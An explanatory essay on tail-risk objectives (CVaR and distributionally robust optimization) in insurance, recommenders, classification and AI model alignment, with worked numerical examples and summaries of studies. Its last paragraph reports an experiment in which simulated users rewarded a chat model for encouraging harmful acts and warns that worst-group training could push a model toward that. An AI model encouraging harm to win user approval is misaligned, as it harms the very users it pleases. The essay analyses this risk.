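Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within a stated worst fraction of cases, so unlike value at risk, it rises as the worst losses grow. In the earlier example of 100 people, policy A harmed 95 people by 1 and five by 40, and policy B harmed everyone by 4. Over the worst 5%, A scores 40 and B scores 4. Over the worst 20%, A scores (5 × 40 + 15 × 1)/20 = 10.75 and B still scores 4. A planner who minimizes CVaR would choose B in both cases, although A has the lower mean. A has the lower CVaR only if the planner averages over more than 65% of the people.

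To get these scores, someone has to sort the people by harm, and the order can change with every new policy. Meng and Gower (2023), in *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond*, use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that avoids the sorting:

CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/τ) · average of max(L − η, 0) ]

Here L is each person's loss, τ is the worst fraction and η is a trial threshold. For policy A with τ = 20%, a threshold of 1 leaves five people with an excess of 39 each, or 1.95 averaged over all 100 people, and the formula gives 1 + 1.95/0.2 = 10.75. A threshold of 0 gives 14.75 and a threshold of 10 gives 17.5. No threshold gives less than 10.75, so that is the CVaR. Engineers can adjust η along with the model's parameters during training.

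If τ covers only the single worst case, CVaR is the largest loss, and minimizing it is the maximin rule. If τ covers everyone, CVaR is the ordinary average. Values in between are a compromise, and the depot example shows how much the choice of τ matters. Nine customers live at kilometer 0 and one at kilometer 100. Minimizing CVaR over the worst 10% of customers puts the depot at kilometer 50. Minimizing it over the worst 30% puts the depot at kilometer 0, as minimizing the average does, and gives the remote customer no protection, because each kilometer toward her helps one of the three customers in the tail and hurts the other two.

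### Protecting groups that nobody has named

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst average loss over a set of reweighted populations. It is as if an opponent looked at the model and then chose how much each person counts, within limits, to make the average as bad as possible. CVaR is the version in which nobody can count for more than 1/τ times their usual weight (Mansouri, 2026, *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*). With τ = 5%, the opponent counts policy A's five victims 20 times each and ignores everyone else, which gives an average loss of 40.

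The opponent could have put all the weight on any group that makes up at least τ of the population, which guarantees that such a group's average loss can't exceed the CVaR. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* that this covers groups defined only after the model is in use. A hospital wouldn't need to know in advance that, say, rural patients with two particular illnesses do badly. But the guarantee gives little protection to groups smaller than τ. At τ = 20%, policy A has a CVaR of 10.75, even though five people each have a loss of 40.

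Engineers who know the groups can directly minimize the highest average loss among them. This method, called worst-group training (group DRO), repeatedly raises the weight of groups with high current losses and updates the model. It requires a group label for each training example. *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method also struggles with users who belong to several groups, and that CVaR needs no group labels.

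A simpler approach is to fix the weights once and minimize a weighted average. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Slowik and Bottou, 2022) works out how this approach relates to distributionally robust optimization. In the depot example, kilometer 50 minimizes the weighted average only if the remote customer is counted exactly nine times, and then every other site on the road does too. Any other weight puts the depot at one end of the road.

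### Whose tail

If the insurer with 1,000 claims, ten of them for $50,000, minimizes its average payout, cutting one of those ten claims by $10,000 lowers the average by $10. If it instead minimizes the CVaR of its payouts over the costliest 1% of claims, the same cut lowers the CVaR by $1,000, and savings on the other 990 claims have no effect. If two of the ten patients leave for another plan, the average falls by 9.4%, but the CVaR falls by about 19%, from $50,000 to $40,700.

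An insurer that adopted a "risk-averse" objective, which gives extra weight to the highest costs, would have more reason to refuse or drop its most expensive patients than one that minimized average cost. The objective makes sense for a company that fears bankruptcy because it protects the company from patients' very large bills.

To protect patients, the insurer has to rank people by the harm they suffer. Suppose ten of a plan's 1,000 members need a long-term care hospital. Approving all ten costs the plan $27,000 more per patient than the cheaper substitute, which adds $270 to each member's premiums. If the plan refuses, each of the ten suffers a loss worth h dollars and nobody else loses anything. Approving has the lower CVaR of harm whenever h is above the amount in the table.

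| Worst fraction of members that counts | The plan approves if each patient would lose more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | $270 |
| 10% | $2,700 |
| 50% | $13,500 |
| Everyone | $27,000 |

The last row is the correct total that defenders of the counting view recommend. Each row above it protects the ten patients more strongly, until the plan would spend $27,000 on care that the patient values at $300. This is Harsanyi's objection to maximin, except that here a regulator can choose how far up the table to go, though data cannot determine which row is right.

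An objective that weights the worst outcomes can rank people by how badly they fare or by how much worse they fare than they could have. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rankings can lead to opposite decisions. In its example, one route always takes 30 minutes. Another takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 5 minutes the tenth time, when a fast tunnel is open. The worst tenth of travel times averages 30 minutes on the steady route and 40 on the tunnel route, so the steady route is better by this measure. The tunnel route is better on the worst tenth of regrets, meaning time lost compared with the best choice in hindsight. A driver on the steady route loses 25 minutes whenever the tunnel is open, while a driver on the tunnel route never loses more than 10.

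The second ranking, by avoidable harm, has an advantage for patients because it leaves out dying patients whom no treatment can help. Their outcomes are among the worst whatever the insurer decides, and if they were included, enough of them could fill the tail and crowd out people whom a different decision would have saved. But ranking by avoidable harm depends on the same hard-to-get estimate of what the refused care would have achieved.

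Missing records matter more for an objective that weights the worst outcomes than for an average. If a hospital fails to record an injury, the injured patient appears to have done well and is left out of the worst outcomes. A patient who leaves the plan is also left out unless someone keeps following her.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, examined departures from a service that keeps retraining its model on whoever still uses it. In their model, the number of users from each group in the next round is

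users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

As a group's loss rises, a smaller share of its members stay. The researchers assume that the engineers don't know who belongs to which group or how many groups there are.

Their simplest example has two groups, one that wants the model to predict −1 and one that wants 1, with squared error as the loss. If the groups are the same size, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0, and 37% of each group stays. This fair outcome is unstable. Suppose that, by chance, one group has 1,740 users and the other 1,424, a split of 55% to 45%. The prediction with the lowest average loss is then 0.1 closer to what the larger group wants, so 44% of that group stays, compared with 30% of the smaller one. If each group then gains 1,000 new users, the larger group's share rises to about 55.5%, and the prediction moves again. This continues until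 the model serves one group perfectly. With absolute error, the prediction doesn't shift gradually, because even a tiny majority immediately gets exactly what it wants.

Training a model to minimize average loss can make a service unfair even if it begins with equal groups and equal accuracy, because each new model is trained on data from the people who kept using the service under the last one.

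Hashimoto and colleagues propose a form of DRO. Engineers set a loss threshold, ignore everyone below it, and minimize the average squared excess above it. The researchers prove that if the engineers know a lower limit on the smallest group's share of users, this procedure can bound every group's loss without identifying any group. If the bound is low enough, each group's share also stays above that limit in later rounds. The researchers concede that this condition is hard to check in practice. The bound can also be loose, for instance when a group that does well on average contains a few people who do very badly, and DRO may then concentrate on the wrong group.

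In a simulated classification task with two groups that began equal, accuracy on the minority group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs when the model was trained to minimize average loss. With distributionally robust optimization (DRO), it stayed at about 80%. Even when the smaller group made up only 1% of the data, the model trained with DRO classified 75% of its members correctly.

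The researchers also tested the method on people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five proportions. Then they paid 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each in one of the two dialects, using one of the systems. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. For African-American English, the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

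This is decent evidence that people noticed the improvement, but weaker evidence about who would leave a real service, because the researchers calculated the later user numbers from the survey answers rather than observing anyone leave. The workers also typed whichever dialect the researchers assigned, not necessarily their own. The users who typed the minority dialect ended up happier than the others, probably because they valued completed slang more than completed common words. The training loss therefore only approximated what people wanted.

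A company that loses revenue when users leave has its own reason to weight the worst outcomes, but an insurer that profits when a costly patient leaves doesn't. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against relying on the method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss group it protects may not be the group that has suffered discrimination.

### Tests in recommenders

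Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, looked for the same feedback in film recommendations. They divided users into those who mostly watched popular films, those with mixed tastes, and a niche group, about a fifth of users, who sought out obscure films. They then trained a recommender, simulated users' responses to its suggestions, and retrained it on those responses for ten rounds. The relevance of niche users' recommendations fell from 0.3 to 0.09, but the overall average stayed level, so monitoring only the average would have missed the decline. Scarce data alone doesn't explain it, because the three groups supplied almost equal numbers of ratings. With DRO, the worst-served group's score held steady.

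The researchers also compared training methods on stored histories from a film site and from Amazon book reviews. The table shows the share of users' held-out choices that appeared in their top 100 recommendations. The middle column shows results for a method that gives extra weight to rarer groups. The last column shows results for a version of worst-group training that smooths each group's loss over many batches before adjusting the group's weight, because one batch may contain few members of a small group.

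| Users | Average-loss training | Extra weight for rarer groups | Smoothed worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, popular tastes | 45.7% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| Films, mixed tastes | 26.1% | 26.0% | 28.8% |
| Films, niche tastes | 19.3% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Films, everyone | 35.6% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Books, popular tastes | 12.9% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Books, mixed tastes | 12.3% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
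| Books, niche tastes | 15.3% | 19.4% | 16.1% |
| Books, everyone | 13.0% | 13.0% | 14.6% |

The book results are more instructive because the smallest group, niche readers, already got the best recommendations. Giving rarer groups extra weight helped niche readers further but made recommendations worse for readers with popular tastes, who became the worst served. Worst-group training, which is based on losses instead of group sizes, helped all three groups. The overall average also rose in both datasets, so protecting the worst-served users involved almost no tradeoff.

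CVaR doesn't need the groups, but it is harder to use. In *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023) trained recommenders on the 30% of users with the highest losses and measured the results for the worst-served 30% of new users. On a dataset of 571,355 people's song histories, the top 50 recommendations included 9.45% of these users' held-out songs with ordinary training and 7.81% with plain CVaR. Plain CVaR also lowered the average for all users from 35.4% to 32.3%. In all three datasets, it did worse than ordinary training for the worst-served users.

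The threshold was largely to blame. A user just below it has no influence on training and a user just above it has full influence, so the set of users who count keeps changing from step to step. Plain CVaR hadn't settled after 50 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training settled in about ten. Togashi and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one, and the worst-served users' score rose to 9.83%, with the average at 35.9%. The gain was small, about 4%, but it didn't make results worse for other users. Both studies used stored data, so they show that predictions of past choices improved, not that users were happier.

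Since then, researchers have applied DRO to recommenders in ways that don't always concern badly served people. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) uses worst-group training in recommenders built on language models, but it groups tokens (pieces of text) by how much the model relies on the wording of its instructions instead of the user's history. The method improved accuracy and fairness. In *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (2026), the worst case is a pessimistic guess about how one user would rate the items on a list. That could help a user whose tastes the service barely knows, but it doesn't move effort from well-served users to badly served ones.

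### Small samples and false alarms

Only about nτ of n records carry information about the worst fraction τ. If τ is 1%, that is 100 of 10,000 patients. Mansouri proves that the error in estimating CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nτ), so the error here is about ten times what it would be if all 10,000 records counted. An insurer that wanted 10,000 informative records would need a million patients.

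Protecting privacy makes this worse. Changing one record among 10,000 can move the average by at most a ten-thousandth of the largest possible loss, but it can move the CVaR over the worst 1% by a hundredth. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is in the data, and the noise must be proportional to how far one record can move the result. Patients in the tail often have rare conditions, which makes them the easiest to recognize and gives them the most reason to want that protection. These limits are mathematically proven, so no algorithm can avoid them.

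Mislabeled records also tend to end up among the highest losses. Suppose 3% of 1,000 records have the wrong label. A good model predicts the right answer for those 30 records, so their measured losses are large. If engineers train on the 5% of records with the highest losses, up to 30 of those 50 may be mislabeled, and the model gets better at reproducing the errors.

*Contextures* (2025) tested CVaR and another form of DRO on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants that researchers use to evaluate predictions of reoffending. Both methods were less accurate than average-loss training, overall and for the worst-off group, which they are meant to help. Their results also fluctuated during training. Removing suspected outliers changed their performance greatly, and adding wrong labels made it much worse but barely affected average-loss training. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution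 Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025) likewise argues that noisy records limit how well DRO works for recommender systems.

One response is DORO, a method that sets aside the highest losses as probable errors and applies DRO to the rest. This works only if the highest losses really are errors. An engineer who set aside the worst 5% of outcomes under policy A would remove all five victims and conclude that nobody suffers more than 1. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and reject bad data, since the two look the same from the numbers alone. An insurer is better placed than a recommender to tell them apart, because a nurse can read the files of the 50 patients who seem to have done worst.

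### When reweighting does nothing, or costs too much

Large models can often fit every training example almost perfectly. Once every training loss is zero, any weighted average of the losses is also zero, so changing the weights doesn't change the objective. People in a small group may still get bad predictions on new data, but the training objective no longer reflects this.

Engineers avoid this by stopping training early or by penalizing complicated models. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained CVaR models to sort photographs of celebrities by whether the person was blond, a task on which ordinary models do worst for blond men. When they chose the training length and penalties that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a separate set of photographs labeled by group, the CVaR model got 64.4% right for its worst group. When they chose them for the best overall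 accuracy, it got 36.1%, lower than the 47.2% of a carefully tuned ordinary model. So CVaR can be trained without group labels, but tuning it well still requires them.

The same experiments show how a tail objective can hurt everyone else.

| Training method | Group labels in training? | Accuracy, worst group | Accuracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | No | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| CVaR | No | 64.4% | 82.5% |
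| Just Train Twice | No | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group | Yes | 88.9% | 92.9% |

CVaR gained 17 points for the worst group but lost 13 overall. Most of that loss was avoidable, because worst-group training did much better on both measures. CVaR mostly gave extra weight to the wrong photographs, and even at its best setting it did so for only 13% of those in the worst group.

Liu and colleagues' own remedy, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model that counts those examples many times. Here the list of mistakes included nearly 95% of the worst group. Keeping the list fixed seems to matter. On a similar task with photographs of birds, the worst group's accuracy was 88.6% when the researchers updated the list every 50 passes and 77.1% when they updated it every ten. CVaR in effect updates its list at every step.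 Across four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between average-loss and worst-group training.

Sometimes, however, the sacrifice is real, such as when one setting has to serve everyone. In the earlier music example, 2% of listeners want only jazz, the rest want none, and average-loss training plays everyone 2% jazz. Minimizing CVaR over the worst 2% plays everyone 50% jazz, which nobody wants. The jazz listeners' error drops from 0.96 to 0.25, everyone else's rises from almost nothing to 0.25, and the average error becomes about 13 times as large. Papadaki and colleagues note that, more generally, if the tail is small enough, the safest classifier gives every answer the same probability, whatever the question.

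Minimizing CVaR alone can also harm people without helping anyone, because it ignores everyone below the threshold. Suppose policy C harms five people by 4 and everyone else by 1. Over the worst 5%, B and C both score 4, so a planner who minimizes CVaR has no reason to prefer C, although C is better for 95 people and worse for nobody. Papadaki and colleagues therefore minimize a mixture of CVaR and the ordinary average. Even a tiny weight on the average is enough to select C. In the music example, if the average gets 80% of the weight, everyone hears about 22% jazz. Papadaki and colleagues leave the choice of weight to policymakers.

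### Aligning AI models

Developers often steer a trained model toward outputs that score well on some measure of quality. If they maximize the average score, the model may still occasionally produce a terrible output. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) applies CVaR while the model is running, without retraining it. The paper works with diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise from it in small steps. At each step, the program generates several candidates and tends to keep those likely to lead to a good final image. The new part is that "good" combines the average score with the average of the worst scores.

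One test used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, with the prompt "cat" and scored pictures by how small a file they would compress to. Steering by the average alone gave an average score of −73.0, and the worst scores averaged −89.7. The CVaR version improved these to −67.1 and −78.4. On a score for visual appeal, the average of the worst scores rose only from 5.52 to 5.53. It is a little surprising that the overall averages improved too, and Liang and Yu say this isn't guaranteed. Software did all the scoring, so the results don't yet show whether people would notice a difference.

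The tail in this method consists of individual outputs. Suppose 100 people each request 100 images, and 5% of all the images are terrible. The CVaR is the same whether everyone gets five terrible images or five people get only terrible images. To detect that a model fails mainly on requests in one language or dialect, its developers would have to average the scores for each person or group and then look for the worst averages.

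Worst-group training can protect people who use chat models. Developers estimate how satisfied each group of human raters is with the model's answers, and train the model to raise the lowest figure. Suppose 90% of raters give blunt answers 8 out of 10 and gentle answers 6, while the other 10% give them 2 and 7. Blunt answers have the higher average, 7.4 compared with 6.1. But the lowest group rating is 2 for blunt answers and 6 for gentle ones, so worst-group training favors gentle answers. A model that could tell which group it was talking to could give each group the style it prefers.

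The method needs scores that mean the same thing in every group. If one group of raters never gives more than 4, it will always look the least satisfied, and the method will keep prioritizing it even when its score can't rise any further. Measuring how far each group's score falls below its own best possible score would help, for the same reason that regret can be a better measure than travel time.

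Raising the satisfaction of the least satisfied users can also harm them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2% of simulated users rewarded the chat model for encouraging them to do something harmful. These users would probably be the least satisfied with a model that refused to encourage them. Training for the least satisfied group would then push the model to encourage them, leaving them worse off.
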